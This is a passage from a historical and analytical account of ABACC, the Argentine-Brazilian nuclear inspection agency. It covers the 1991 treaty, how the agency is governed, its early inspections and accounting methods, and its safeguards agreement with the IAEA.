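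Campos worried about industrial espionage. Brazil's navy had developed its own centrifuges in secret, and an inspector who measures the uranium in a centrifuge plant may also learn how the centrifuges work. The IAEA recruits inspectors from many countries, including countries whose companies sell enriched uranium. With ABACC as an intermediary, Brazil could have its material checked without relying entirely on the IAEA, which many Brazilians distrusted.

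But ABACC's inspectors in Brazil would be Argentines, and some would come from Argentina's own enrichment programme. That background would help them notice a hidden pipe, but it would help them just as much to copy a design. The cotton could only protect Brazilian secrets if Brazil trusted Argentina more than it trusted the IAEA's member states. It apparently did, after the two countries' visits to each other's secret plants, which had begun in 1987. In 1985, Brazilian officers had told diplomats about the danger from Argentina, and the same plan would have made little sense to them.

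The negotiators kept the two national commissions, which would train and supply the inspectors, and set up a small agency above them. They did not want to go as far as copying Euratom, which would have meant handing all inspection to a single regional body. They also left out the provision for other Latin American members that Alfonsín's government had wanted in 1986, so they never had to agree terms with a third country.

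### What the treaty requires

Argentina and Brazil signed the treaty in Guadalajara, Mexico, on 18 July 1991, less than eight months after Foz do Iguaçu. Collor was there for the first Ibero-American summit, where he spoke that day, according to a review published by FUNAG (1991), a foundation attached to Brazil's foreign ministry. According to *"A verification cotton" between crystals*, the two presidents signed the treaty, but the signatures in the official text are those of their foreign ministers, Francisco Rezek and Guido Di Tella. Both congresses approved it, as ABACC notes, and it came into force on 12 December 1991.

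Article I commits both countries to use all nuclear material and facilities under their control "exclusively for peaceful purposes". They may not test, make, acquire, store or deploy nuclear weapons, or take any part in others doing so.

The same article also bans peaceful nuclear explosions, which both governments had long wanted to keep the right to conduct. The stated reason is that nobody can at present tell a peaceful explosive device from a military one, and the ban lasts "for as long as this technical limitation remains". This let the diplomats give up the explosions without abandoning their old legal argument that they were legitimate. To use the loophole, a government would have to show that a device able to dig a canal could not also serve as a bomb, which seems impossible.

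Article IV places all nuclear material in all nuclear activities under the Common System, whereas the NPT requires inspection only in "peaceful" activities. Marzo stressed this difference to his Israeli audience because ABACC could inspect the centrifuges that Brazil's navy kept on a military base. *Nuclear Verification in Argentina and Brazil* (Feu Alvim, Mafra and Raffo, 1997) likewise describes ABACC's safeguards as covering all nuclear material in all installations of both countries. The treaty makes a partial exception for material that is fuelling a submarine or other vehicle, which became important much later.

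The treaty is much weaker on places where no nuclear material has been declared. ABACC may carry out the inspections that the Common System provides for, and that system deals with nuclear material. When an audience member asked Marzo whether ABACC could look into a suspicious press report, he admitted that he could not name a provision that gave it the right, but he was sure it would get access if it had a good reason to ask. He gave the example of a reprocessing plant near Buenos Aires that Argentina had stopped building. Argentina did not have to give ABACC any information about the plant, since it contained no nuclear material. ABACC asked to see it anyway, and its inspectors found that construction had stopped and that parts of the plant had already been dismantled.

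That case was easy, because Argentina had nothing to hide and everybody knew where the plant was. Marzo also argued that a secret plant would be hard to staff, since the few people in either country who understood enrichment or reprocessing all knew each other and nearly all worked with ABACC. But experience in the 1980s suggests otherwise, since even Roberto Ornstein, a senior official of the Argentine commission, had not known about Pilcaniyeu while his colleagues were building it.

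### Who runs the agency

ABACC has two organs, a Commission that supervises and a Secretariat that does the work. Each country appoints two of the four commissioners. In Marzo's time they were a foreign ministry official from each country, the president of Brazil's nuclear commission, and the president of Argentina's regulatory body. These officials are the best able to get answers from a plant's operators, but they also have the most to lose from a bad report about their own country.

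The treaty contains no voting rule or casting vote. It leaves the Commission to write its own rules of procedure, so it does not specify what happens if the two Argentines and the two Brazilians disagree. A third member state or an outside chairman might have broken such a tie, but the two governments evidently chose to risk deadlock rather than risk being outvoted.

The post of Secretary alternates each year between the most senior Argentine and the most senior Brazilian on the staff. The first Secretary had to come from the country that was not hosting the headquarters, which meant an Argentine. ABACC adopted equal numbers of staff from each country, though the treaty does not require it. When Marzo spoke, it had ten professional posts, five for each country. These were the Secretary, a deputy from the other country, and an Argentine and a Brazilian officer for each of planning and evaluation,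 operations, accounting, and technical support. The two governments pay for the agency "on an equitable basis".

Each government proposes inspectors, the Commission approves a list, and the Secretariat chooses from it for each visit. Article XIII contains ABACC's best-known rule, that each country's inspectors inspect the other country's facilities. The inspectors are not permanent staff. During a mission they answer only to the Secretariat, but their employers at home continue to pay their salaries. In the mid-1990s ABACC had about 35 inspectors from each country. It tried to pair a safeguards specialist, who checked the books and measurements, with an engineer who knew that type of plant and looked for changes in its design. ABACC also applied the principle of cross-inspection to laboratory work, sending samples from each country to laboratories in the other.

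The cross-inspection rule gives each inspector a personal reason to be thorough, which Feu Alvim and Guimarães call a natural motivation to prevent a neighbour from getting the bomb. Carlos Feu Alvim was ABACC's first Brazilian Secretary and has an interest in saying so, but the argument is at least partly reasonable, because an Argentine inspector who misses a diversion in Brazil could end up with a nuclear-armed neighbour. Outsiders later asked whether inspectors from two friendly countries might also be inclined to overlook problems.

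The rule puts secrets at risk because it sends the other country's engineers into every sensitive plant. Article XIV therefore forbids ABACC to reveal confidential information about either programme without the consent of both governments. The same duty binds commissioners, staff and inspectors for life, but each country punishes only its own citizens, under its own law. If an Argentine inspector copied a Brazilian centrifuge design and took it home, his punishment would depend on an Argentine court convicting him of a crime that had benefited Argentina. Brazil's main protection was that it could retaliate through its own inspectors in Argentina.

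### A missing cylinder

Suppose a Brazilian fuel plant's ledger lists twelve cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants work with and fuel plants turn into fuel. Each cylinder contains 1,500 kg of uranium enriched to 4 per cent, or 60 kg of uranium-235, which is 0.8 of a significant quantity. Two Argentine inspectors arrive with a list of the twelve serial numbers and find eleven cylinders.

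If the plant's powders had been 60 kg short, the inspectors would have had to start with the measurement errors. But a faulty scale can't explain a missing full cylinder, which weighs nearly three tonnes. Either the cylinder has left the store or the ledger is wrong, so the inspectors ask for the transfer papers. The manager thinks that the cylinder went to another building but cannot find the document. The inspectors have no power to search the site or to accuse anyone, so they record what they saw and what the manager told them, and report to the Secretariat in Rio de Janeiro.

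There the evaluation officers, one from each country, compare the report with what the Brazilian authority sent. They look for a notice of transfer and for another store whose stock has gone up by one cylinder. If they find neither, Article XIII obliges the Secretariat to report the discrepancy to the Commission immediately. All four commissioners learn of it at the same time, so the Argentine government can know about the cylinder as soon as the Brazilian government does. The Commission then informs Brazil of the anomaly, and Article XI requires Brazil to correct it.

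Marzo described a real case, without naming the country, in which an operator refused to give ABACC's inspectors some information. They returned to headquarters unable to reach a conclusion, and the Secretary faxed the four commissioners. The commissioner from that country's foreign ministry told his minister, the minister told the president, and the president ordered the people responsible to cooperate. ABACC had the information a week later. At the IAEA, Marzo said, a problem might wait three months for a meeting of the governing board and take years to settle.

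He was describing his employer's best case. The operator was only withholding information, which a president can order it to release. Finding a cylinder could take longer. A week is still short compared with the months needed to turn low-enriched uranium into weapon parts, but it could be too long for highly enriched uranium metal.

In the likely ending, Brazilian officials find the cylinder in the second building, where staff took delivery but never filed the receipt. The inspectors return, read the serial number, weigh the cylinder, measure the enrichment and apply a seal. The plant corrects its ledger. Under the original plan, the Argentine commission would have written to Brazil about 60 kg of missing uranium-235 before anyone had looked in the second building.

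### If the cylinder does not turn up

Suppose Brazil cannot produce the cylinder, or stops answering. The Commission must tell both governments when one of them has broken the treaty. Its two Brazilian members might refuse to agree that Brazil has done so, and since the treaty has no rule for a tie, they could probably prevent a formal finding. But they could not keep the facts from Argentina, whose commissioners have had the file since the first day. Argentina would then take the matter up with Brazil directly, because the treaty provides for no court or arbitrator and Article XVIII refers every disagreement about the treaty to "the diplomatic channel".

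If Argentina concludes that the breach is serious, Article XIX allows it to end the treaty or suspend all or part of it, and notify the Secretaries-General of the United Nations and the Organization of American States. The treaty does not define "serious", so Argentina would decide for itself, and Brazil could disagree.

The breach clause is a very weak punishment. Either country may already leave the treaty for any reason on six months' notice. The clause lets the injured party leave without that notice or suspend part of the treaty, but it imposes no fine or compensation and does not oblige anyone at the United Nations to act. If Brazil broke the treaty and Argentina ended it in response, Argentine inspectors would lose access to Brazil just when Argentina most needed to know where the uranium was. Brazil would also be free of its obligations under the treaty, which it might welcome if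 it had broken the treaty to build a bomb.

Partial suspension is more useful. For example, Argentina could close one of its plants to Brazilian inspectors and keep inspecting in Brazil for as long as Brazil allowed it. Brazil would lose some of the information about Argentina that it once had to get from spies. The notice to the United Nations would also reach the countries that sold Brazil reactors and fuel, which had cut off other customers for less serious reasons.

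So the treaty's best protection against cheating comes earlier, in the rules that give both governments the same report within days. Those rules work if the president of the inspected country wants the problem solved, as the president did in Marzo's case. Marzo told his audience that access was easy while relations were good, and that he did not know what would happen if they went bad.

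## Opening the agency and making the first inspections, 1991–1993

ABACC had no office, staff or money when the foreign ministers signed the treaty creating it in July 1991. Its Secretariat opened in Rio de Janeiro a year later and sent out its first inspectors before the end of 1992, 12 to 17 months after the signing. But the two national commissions had already started inspecting each other's plants in 1991.

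### From the signing to the first declarations

Ratification took just under five months, and the treaty came into force on 12 December 1991. The two governments then had to set up the agency it described. *Nuclear co-operation in South America*, a 1994 IAEA article by Marzo, Biaggio and Ratio, recounts that the first months of 1992 were spent finding premises, appointing staff, securing money and writing regulations. The treaty had left open how the Commission's four members would make decisions. The Commission's rules of procedure require unanimity, so either country can block a decision.

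In March 1992 ABACC signed a headquarters agreement with Brazil, which set out the legal privileges of its officials. The Secretariat began work in July. *Argentina-Brazil Nuclear Non-Proliferation Initiatives* (Redick 1994) names Jorge Coll of Argentina as Secretary for that year and Carlos Feu Alvim of Brazil for the next. Setting up the office had taken seven months, longer than ratification, and very little of the work required nuclear expertise. The governments could probably have done some of it while their congresses were considering the treaty.

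Early in September, each country gave ABACC its initial inventory. Nicolás (1997), who worked at ABACC, reports in *ABACC's Records Auditing Procedures* that each inventory covered the material in all the country's nuclear activities as of 30 June 1992, and that regular reports of changes began to arrive at the same time. ABACC's staff had started building a system in July to keep the accounts on personal computers.

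Both governments had only two months to list all their nuclear material, but they had already done some of the work. Marzo said in his talk in Israel that they had exchanged lists of their material and facilities in January 1991. The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), an American research group, published the transcript as *Afternoon Session*. An article in Nuclear Engineering International places an exchange of inventory declarations earlier, under Presidents Sarney and Alfonsín. That account carries some weight because Feu Alvim co-wrote it, but Marzo gives a month and took part in the work himself.

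### Which inspection was the first?

The visits of the 1980s were tours, and the visitors had no declared figures to check. *Nuclear Rapprochement in Argentina and Brazil* (Doyle, 1999), a summary of a workshop for former officials and scholars, nevertheless calls them "reciprocal inspections". It traces them to December 1986, when Brazil let Argentine officials into a laboratory where its navy had secretly studied enrichment and reprocessing.

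The presidents' declaration of 28 November 1990 led to more serious inspections, which probably began after that month. Marzo said that the two countries put mutual inspection into practice between December 1990 and December 1991, and that they started "a kind of ad hoc inspection regime" before they signed the treaty. He mentioned this regime together with the exchange of lists in January. An inspector therefore probably first compared a neighbour's uranium with a written list between January and July 1991, when no treaty yet gave inspectors a right to be there.

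Start-up time, however, is measured up to the first inspection by ABACC itself, and ABACC's staff disagree about when that was. Marzo showed his Israeli audience a count of 11 inspections in 1992 and 35 in 1993. Of the 11, six were checks of a plant's design and five were checks of material. ABACC's *1991-1992* (2025), an entry in the agency's online history, also places the first inspections in the same period as the opening of the headquarters. But Nicolás writes that the inspections "began in March 1993".

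Marzo's date is more believable. His table lists 114 days of work by inspectors in 1992, 28 of them at plants, and ABACC had to pay expenses for those days. A chart in Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues (2021), in *30 years of ABACC*, also starts in 1992, though this is hardly independent evidence. Nicolás was writing about the auditing of records, so he may have meant the first inspections that included a regular audit.

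The month is harder to establish, partly because the series of ABACC's *Annual Reports* begins with 1993. ABACC can't have inspected anything before July 1992, when the Secretariat opened. The five checks on material almost certainly came after early September, because the inspectors had no inventory to compare with their findings until then. A design check could have come a little earlier, because it requires only the operator's description of the plant. The range is therefore 12 to 17 months from the signing, and the upper half is more likely. If Nicolás is right after all, the figure is 20 months.

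### Inspectors on loan

Redick counted about sixteen staff at ABACC, eight of them professionals, and about fifty inspectors. The professionals were probably the Secretary, his deputy and the six technical officers whom Marzo and colleagues mention. ABACC spent about $2 million a year, not counting equipment or the salaries of the borrowed inspectors. It could attract good people to its permanent posts because, by Marzo's estimate, it paid about twice what similar jobs paid at home.

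ABACC had very little inspecting to do at first. In 1993 its inspectors worked a total of 373 days, including 106 at plants. At about 220 working days a year each, two full-time employees could have done all of it. ABACC had fifty inspectors on its list mainly because it wanted specialists in each type of plant and needed inspectors from each country to inspect the other.

The other 267 days were mostly spent on work at headquarters. Before an inspection, the staff in Rio briefed the inspectors on the plant and any unexplained differences in its accounts, and gave them seals, sampling flasks and instruments. Afterwards, the inspectors returned to write a report detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the inspection to follow, because they would soon be back at their usual jobs and ABACC did not want to keep phoning them with questions.

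ABACC also had to design an audit that a reactor engineer with no bookkeeping experience could carry out. Nicolás describes the version in use by 1997. A computer prints the stock shown in the plant's books at the last inspection, along with every change the country has reported since. The inspector adds any changes too recent to have been reported and compares the total with the operator's ledger.

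Suppose a plant's books showed 900 kg of uranium at the last inspection. The plant has since reported receipts of 200 kg and shipments of 150 kg, and last week it received another 50 kg. The ledger should show 1,000 kg. If it shows 980 kg, the inspector tries to find the cause on the spot. The cause may be a late report, a rounding adjustment or a typing error at ABACC, and each has its own code on the form. Measurement error can't explain the gap, because the inspector is comparing one set of books with another. If he can't resolve the discrepancy, the plant or the national authority has to explain it in writing, and the discrepancy stays on a list that ABACC sends to the authority every month.

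This worked so soon only because plant operators were used to keeping records. Those at the imported reactors already kept accounts of their nuclear material for the IAEA, and each national commission had specialists who understood them, though Brazil's safeguards division had only six people when Marzo worked there. Rio also had a safeguards laboratory, built in 1983 with IAEA support. ABACC avoided the cost of building its own laboratory by sending samples to this and other existing ones, but Marzo complained that moving samples around South America was difficult and expensive.

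Moving the inspectors was easier, because an Argentine needed no visa for Brazil and the flight from Buenos Aires to Rio took about three hours.

ABACC was still short of equipment. It had planned to buy about $1.5 million worth, but when Marzo and colleagues wrote in 1994, it had completed only a first stage costing $150,000 and part of a second costing $500,000. It had therefore made all its inspections up to then with less than half of the planned equipment.

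ABACC had its own metal seals. The staff put a unique mark inside each one and photographed the mark before use. When an inspector removed a seal, he took it back to Rio, where the staff cut it open and compared the mark with the photograph. A forger would have had to copy a mark that he could not see without breaking the seal.

Marzo admitted that ABACC lacked both money and experience with cameras. When he gave his talk in the mid-1990s, ABACC was only just installing its first camera system at Brazil's enrichment plant, using $400,000 worth of equipment from the US Department of Energy. So during 1992 and 1993 it had no cameras monitoring the plant between inspections.

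The same department gave a lot of support for training. ABACC held two seminars for inspectors in 1992, one in Argentina and one in Brazil, and in June 1993 the Argentine authority ran a month-long course for inspectors from both countries. Oliveira (2014) adds that ABACC had technical help from the IAEA and Euratom. He particularly values the exercises with the Americans in which several laboratories compared their results, since these can show a laboratory that its measurements are off.

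### Measuring uranium inside a running plant

Most of the sixty or so sites on ABACC's list were laboratories and small research facilities with little nuclear material. They could still be awkward to inspect because, as Marzo and colleagues explain, they often changed their processes and many of their designers had given no thought to inspection. But ABACC worried most about how to inspect two enrichment plants, the Argentine one at Pilcaniyeu and the Brazilian navy's at Iperó.

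ABACC could draw on methods from other countries for centrifuge plants such as Iperó. Marzo and Biaggio (1997) report in *Basic Aspects of a Safeguards Approach for a Gaseous Diffusion Enrichment Plant* that ABACC found very little on gaseous diffusion plants like Pilcaniyeu. Reilly, Royce and colleagues note in *DOE-ARN Method to Verify Uranium Inventory* that no such plant had come under IAEA safeguards before.

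In a diffusion plant, gas molecules containing uranium-235 pass through porous barriers slightly more easily because they are lighter, but each stage raises the proportion of uranium-235 by only about a relative 0.4 per cent. Marzo and Biaggio calculate that a diffusion plant needs about 1,400 stages to turn natural uranium into uranium enriched to 3 per cent; a centrifuge plant needs about 50.

All these stages are full of gas. Pilcaniyeu's nominal capacity was 20,000 separative work units a year, a unit that measures the effort of enrichment. Marzo and Biaggio estimate that a diffusion plant holds between 0.1 and 0.3 kg of uranium for each unit of yearly capacity. At full capacity, Pilcaniyeu would therefore hold between 2 and 6 tonnes, while a centrifuge plant of the same capacity would hold about 10 kg. Inspectors have to measure the uranium while the plant is running, because if the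 operator emptied the machinery to weigh the uranium, the plant would take months to return to normal working conditions.

The inspectors treat the store and the process building as separate material balance areas. In the store, they check that nobody has removed or replaced the contents of the cylinders, and they measure those holding enriched uranium most carefully. In the process building, they check that the number of modules, or groups of stages, matches the operator's declaration. They also check the pipes between the cascade and the station where cylinders are connected, since a hidden pipe could carry uranium that the accounts don't record.

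The inspectors then have to measure the uranium inside the stages. About three-quarters of it is gas, and the rest is solid, mostly stuck to the barriers and other inner surfaces. Uranium-235 gives off gamma rays at 185.7 kiloelectronvolts. The inspectors place a detector by a diffuser, count the rays at that energy and convert the count into a mass of uranium-235. They do this for a sample of diffusers and work out a total for the plant. Marzo and Biaggio put the uncertainty at about 3 per cent.

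This is accurate enough for a small plant. If Pilcaniyeu held 6 tonnes, all enriched to 5 per cent, the highest level for which Argentina designed the plant, the machinery would contain 300 kg of uranium-235. A 3 per cent error would be 9 kg, far below the significant quantity of 75 kg. In practice much of the gas would be less enriched, so the error would be smaller. But in a plant fifty times the size, the same calculation gives an error of 450 kg, or six significant quantities.

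Without the gamma-ray measurement, a dishonest operator could remove uranium from the plant and claim that it was still inside the diffusers.

The method was probably not ready for the first inspections, however. Argentina and the United States began working on it in 1992, and tested several techniques at American plants and at Pilcaniyeu. The papers that Marzo and Biaggio cite for the method date from 1994 to 1997, but ABACC considered the plant's initial inventory verified in December 1993. Its inspectors may have used an early, less accurate version, or accepted the operator's figure for the uranium inside the machinery. There may also have been little uranium to measure, since Marzo said in his talk that the plant had closed for reconstruction.

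Iperó posed a different difficulty. The centrifuges held so little uranium that inspectors could account for nearly all of the plant's uranium by checking cylinders. But an operator can reconnect centrifuges to reach a higher enrichment, and the plant settles into the new arrangement within hours. An accurate count of the uranium is therefore a poor guide to what the plant is making a few days later. Marzo and Biaggio consider unannounced inspections, or something equivalent, a key element at such plants, but ABACC did not begin them until early 1995.

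### What ABACC had verified by the end of 1993

ABACC kept accounts of all the nuclear material in both countries from the start. The IAEA was already inspecting the imported reactors and their fuel, so ABACC first inspected the plants and material that the IAEA did not cover. It finished these inspections in December 1993, according to Marzo and colleagues, whose article gives a total of 56 inspections by then. The table in the ISIS transcript gives 46. Both figures come from Marzo, so he probably counted differently the second time.

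Redick reports that ABACC had inspected slightly less than half of about sixty facilities by mid-September 1993 and, according to Argentine sources, finished by the end of the year. It is hard to believe that ABACC inspected thirty more facilities in under four months, since it made only 35 inspections in all of 1993. But it could well have finished the smaller group that the IAEA did not cover, which it inspected first.

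Inspectors checked the complete inventory only after the IAEA joined. ABACC and the IAEA began this check in June 1994 and had nearly finished by March 1995. ABACC made 186 inspections in 1994, more than five times as many as in 1993.

Even a perfectly accurate inventory for 30 June 1992 would not have shown what the enrichment plants had produced before that date, and no inspector had tracked their output in the 1980s.

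Inspectors can partly reconstruct past production from the depleted uranium that enrichment leaves behind. The uranium-235 that goes into a plant must equal the uranium-235 that comes out, so

feed × 0.711% = product × its enrichment + depleted uranium × its enrichment

where 0.711 per cent is the share of uranium-235 in natural uranium by weight. Imagine a plant that has only ever made 4 per cent uranium and has 8 tonnes of depleted uranium at 0.3 per cent. It must have taken in about 9 tonnes of natural uranium and produced about 1 tonne of enriched uranium. If the operator can account for only 900 kg of that, the inspectors know that they should ask about the other 100 kg.

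But suppose the operator has hidden the 100 kg along with the 800 kg of depleted uranium left over from making it. The inspectors will then find 900 kg of enriched uranium and 7.2 tonnes of depleted uranium, and these figures match. To discover the fraud, they would need to know how much natural uranium the plant had received over the years. They could not learn this from ABACC's accounts, because ABACC's control begins only after a plant has purified the uranium and it had no accounts for the years before 1992.

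The IAEA tried to fill this gap. It was especially careful because South Africa had recently revealed, while the IAEA was checking that country's inventory, that it had built and dismantled nuclear weapons. Two IAEA delegations toured Argentina and Brazil within six months and asked about yellowcake production and enrichment levels. Marzo thought "perhaps" some of their questions had gone unanswered, though he believed the delegations were happy with the process. At the time of his talk, the IAEA had not set a date for finishing.

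### How long it took

The table shows intervals from three possible starting points: the cooperation agreement of 17 May 1980, the presidents' declaration of 28 November 1990, and the signing of the treaty on 18 July 1991. The intervals run from calendar month to calendar month.

| Event | Date | From the 1980 agreement | From the 1990 declaration | From the 1991 signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First inspections between the two commissions | January–July 1991 | 10 years 8 months to 11 years 2 months | 2–8 months | Before the signing |
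| First inspection by ABACC | July–December 1992 | 12 years 2 months to 12 years 7 months | 20–25 months | 12–17 months |
| Initial inventory verified at plants outside IAEA safeguards | December 1993 | 13 years 7 months | 3 years 1 month | 2 years 5 months |
| IAEA agreement in force | March 1994 | 13 years 10 months | 3 years 4 months | 2 years 8 months |

The last column leaves out work done before the governments signed the treaty, which makes ABACC look faster than it was. By then, specialists had drafted the common system, the governments had exchanged lists of material, and the commissions had begun to inspect each other. Two states that signed a treaty first and did this work afterwards would need longer than 12 to 17 months.

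Counting from 1980, by contrast, overstates how long the preparation took, because for most of the next ten years the two countries were not preparing to inspect anything. Their contacts in that period were still useful, but much of the delay came from waiting for a Brazilian president who was able and willing to agree to inspections.

The 1990 declaration is the fairest starting point, because by then both presidents had agreed to inspections and a common system. Counting instead from July, when the specialists started drafting that system, adds four months to each figure in the column and puts ABACC's first inspection between 24 and 29 months after the work began. That is still quick for a new international agency, but about twice the time from the signing to the first inspection.

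The commissions started much sooner than ABACC did, inspecting each other within eight months of the declaration with their own staff and no new organisation. Setting up ABACC took longer, but it gave the two countries a legal right to inspect, a single set of accounts and an agency that could look into a discrepancy before the governments quarrelled over it.

The agreement with the IAEA took longest, mainly because Brazil's congress was slow to approve it. Marzo thought the delay had helped, since it gave ABACC time to get ready.

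Having only two members clearly saved time. Only two congresses had to approve the treaty, and the sites held so little material that the equivalent of two full-time inspectors could do the first full year's work. The contacts of the 1980s made it easier to let a neighbour's engineers into secret plants. But the ledgers, the safeguards specialists and the laboratory in Rio came largely from the IAEA inspections that foreign suppliers had insisted on since the 1960s. Two friendly states without that history would have had to train their plant operators in nuclear accounting before inspectors had any books to check.

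## Linking the agency to the IAEA, 1991–1998

On 13 December 1991, Presidents Menem and Collor signed an agreement in Vienna that opened all the nuclear material in their countries to IAEA inspectors. Hans Blix signed for the IAEA and Jorge Coll for ABACC, the other two parties to what is known as the Quadripartite Agreement. The IAEA's board of governors had approved the text on 7 December, five days before ABACC legally came into existence.

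Marzo recalled that the specialists who drafted the common system heard nothing about international safeguards between July and November 1990. They had already started inspecting each other's plants when their governments told them to negotiate with the IAEA as well, and the news surprised them. The presidents had provided for such talks in their declaration of November 1990. The negotiators finished in just over a year.

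### What each party wanted

Argentina and Brazil approached the IAEA without waiting a few years to get ABACC working first, because inspecting each other did little to reassure anyone else. Some American and West European observers feared that the two countries were becoming close enough to build a bomb together, according to *"A verification cotton" between crystals*. A jointly controlled inspectorate could not allay that fear, because two governments building a secret bomb together could tell their inspectors to look elsewhere. The two governments also wanted to bring the Treaty of Tlatelolco into force, which requires every member to have a safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

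Starting early also let the two states shape the terms. Their specialists could still adapt the common system to the IAEA's rules, and in return the IAEA accepted the system as the basis of the agreement. The preamble notes that the two states "voluntarily requested" IAEA safeguards. Both states had refused to join the NPT for more than twenty years, and this wording let them accept inspections without joining the treaty. They wanted other countries to notice, so they circulated the full text at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 22 January 1992, before either congress had approved it (Conference on Disarmament, 1992). They also wanted to protect their technical secrets and keep the right to fuel a nuclear submarine, for which the agreement has special procedures.

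The IAEA wanted access to the enrichment plants at Pilcaniyeu and Iperó, and it did not want to depend on ABACC for information about them. ABACC had no staff to negotiate, so the Argentine and Brazilian governments negotiated for it. They obtained a promise that the IAEA would treat ABACC no worse than any regional inspectorate of comparable independence and technical effectiveness, which at the time could only mean Euratom. The IAEA could still decide that a new agency was not yet comparable, which made the promise weaker than it looks.

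### The terms

The agreement has 98 articles and a protocol of 19 more, all reprinted in the Centre for International Law's *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991). Most of this was not new. Redick explains that the negotiators modelled it on the Euratom countries' agreement with the IAEA. That agreement provides for much the same safeguards as the IAEA's standard agreement for NPT members. Working from an existing text helps to explain how the negotiators finished in a year.

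The agreement's first article differs from the standard text by covering military as well as peaceful nuclear activities, as the treaty between Argentina and Brazil does. The IAEA could therefore inspect the Brazilian navy's centrifuges too.

The IAEA gets its figures from ABACC, which gets them from the national commissions. ABACC must report each month's changes in stock within 30 days of the end of that month. If a plant ships a cylinder of uranium on 1 May, the IAEA may not learn of it until 30 June. That delay is acceptable for low-enriched uranium but far too long for highly enriched uranium metal, which a state could turn into weapon parts in little more than a week. The IAEA therefore has to rely on inspections for the metal. ABACC must also report without delay if it believes an unusual amount of material has gone missing.

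Several articles protect secrets. A government can ask the IAEA to read sensitive design documents at the plant or at ABACC's office instead of taking copies to Vienna. It can have a separate material balance area drawn around a secret process, so that inspectors measure what enters and leaves without studying what happens inside. Either government can also reject any inspector the IAEA proposes. Inspectors from countries that sold enriched uranium had been one of the main worries of Brazil's naval experts, and Brazil could use this power to keep them out. If it rejected so many that inspections suffered, the IAEA's board could take up the matter.

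The hardest question was how far the IAEA should rely on ABACC. Article 32 requires the IAEA to "make full use" of the common system and avoid repeating ABACC's work unnecessarily. But Article 2 requires it to make independent measurements, and the protocol requires each body to reach its own conclusions. Marzo pointed out that these duties conflict. If the IAEA measures nothing that ABACC has already measured, it has to trust ABACC's results, while repeating every measurement saves it no work. The agreement leaves the balance to detailed arrangements for each plant, to be negotiated later.

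The IAEA can ask for a special inspection if it thinks that ABACC's information is inadequate. It needs the agreement of ABACC and the government concerned to go beyond the usual places. If they refuse, the dispute can go to five arbitrators. ABACC and the two states choose two, the IAEA chooses two, and those four elect a chairman. Choosing the arbitrators and electing the chairman can each take 30 days before anyone may ask the president of the International Court of Justice to intervene, so two months could pass before the tribunal has all five members. In urgent cases, the IAEA's board can demand action immediately. If the board finds that the IAEA cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons, the government cannot take that finding to arbitration.

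The board could then report the country to the United Nations Security Council, as NTI notes in its summary. The treaty between Argentina and Brazil had no comparable penalty.

### How the protocol divides the work

Under the protocol, ABACC keeps the central accounts for both countries. It tells the IAEA which inspection methods it plans to use at each plant and how many days they will take. ABACC, the IAEA and the government concerned then agree on how much inspection each plant will get, and the IAEA must take ABACC's inspections into account when deciding how many of its own to make.

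The agreement limits the IAEA's routine inspections of a plant according to how much nuclear material it holds, measured in "effective kilograms". For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, this is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A fuel plant that handles 10 tonnes a year at 4 per cent, and never holds more than that, would have at most 16 effective kilograms (10,000 × 0.04²) at any time.

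10,000 kg × 0.04² = 16 effective kilograms

For a plant of this kind, the yearly limit is 100 inspector-days plus 0.4 of a day for each effective kilogram, or about 106 days. Natural uranium counts for one ten-thousandth of its weight, so a laboratory with 300 kg of it has only 0.03 effective kilograms. Any site with 5 effective kilograms or less gets at most one routine inspection a year.

Several articles of the protocol set out how ABACC and the IAEA carry out joint inspections. They plan their visits together. At the plant they select items at random, take their samples from the same items at the same time, and can have the samples analysed separately. Afterwards ABACC sends the IAEA its inspection report, and the IAEA tells ABACC its results and how much material it considers unaccounted for in each area. A liaison committee of all the parties meets at least once a year to review how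 well this is working.

Sharing samples saves the operator a lot of work but gives up some protection. In the store of 200 drums, a thief who needs to empty 15 might refill them with worthless material. Inspectors who sample 29 drums at random have about a 10 per cent chance of missing all 15. If ABACC and the IAEA each chose 29 drums separately, the chance that both would miss them would be about 1 per cent, but when they sample the same 29, it stays at about 10 per cent. Analysing the shared samples separately still protects against a bad or dishonest laboratory, but it can't detect a change in a drum that nobody sampled. The two bodies could recover most of the lost protection by sampling more drums together, though this would mean more work for the operator.

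Unannounced inspections are the hardest to share, since each additional person who knows the date might reveal it. Under the protocol, the two bodies need to coordinate them only as far as feasible. Marzo described how ABACC kept its own visits to the Brazilian enrichment plant secret, even within its planning office, where he worked beside an Argentine colleague, Biaggio. Biaggio would tell him that an inspection was likely in the next four weeks, but Marzo, as a Brazilian, would learn nothing more until it was over.

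The team consisted of an Argentine inspector and an Argentine ABACC officer. They needed up to three days to assemble in Rio, prepare and reach the plant, but the operator didn't know about the inspection until they arrived, and could then delay them for no more than two hours. If no Brazilian official arrived in that time, they went in without one. Two hours is probably too short to reconnect a cascade of centrifuges and hide what it had been doing, but might be enough to move a few small cylinders. Marzo admitted that military rank and the other secret installations on the base caused many practical difficulties.

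### Waiting for the Brazilian congress

The agreement came into force on 4 March 1994, almost 27 months after the presidents signed it. The treaty between Argentina and Brazil had taken less than five months.

The Argentine congress approved the agreement easily. Redick reports that Menem's government submitted it in February 1992, the lower house passed it in July, and the senate approved it unanimously in August. The opposition Radical Party supported it alongside Menem's Peronists, which is not surprising, since Alfonsín, a Radical, had first proposed mutual inspection.

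Brazil took far longer, and had still not ratified the agreement when Redick's article appeared in January 1994. Redick blames political disruption and a lack of leadership. Collor had signed the agreement and had overruled the armed forces on nuclear policy, but the Brazilian congress impeached him for corruption in 1992, and he resigned at the end of the year. Distrust of the IAEA may have added to the delay, because this agreement, unlike the earlier treaty, admitted inspectors from outside the region to the navy's enrichment plant. But the same congress had approved the earlier treaty quickly while Collor was secure, so the political crisis is probably the main explanation.

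The agreement could not take effect until all the parties had completed their own procedures, so Argentina waited a year and a half for Brazil after the Argentine senate had voted. Having only two countries in the agreement reduced the number of congresses that could delay it, but did not limit how long either could do so.

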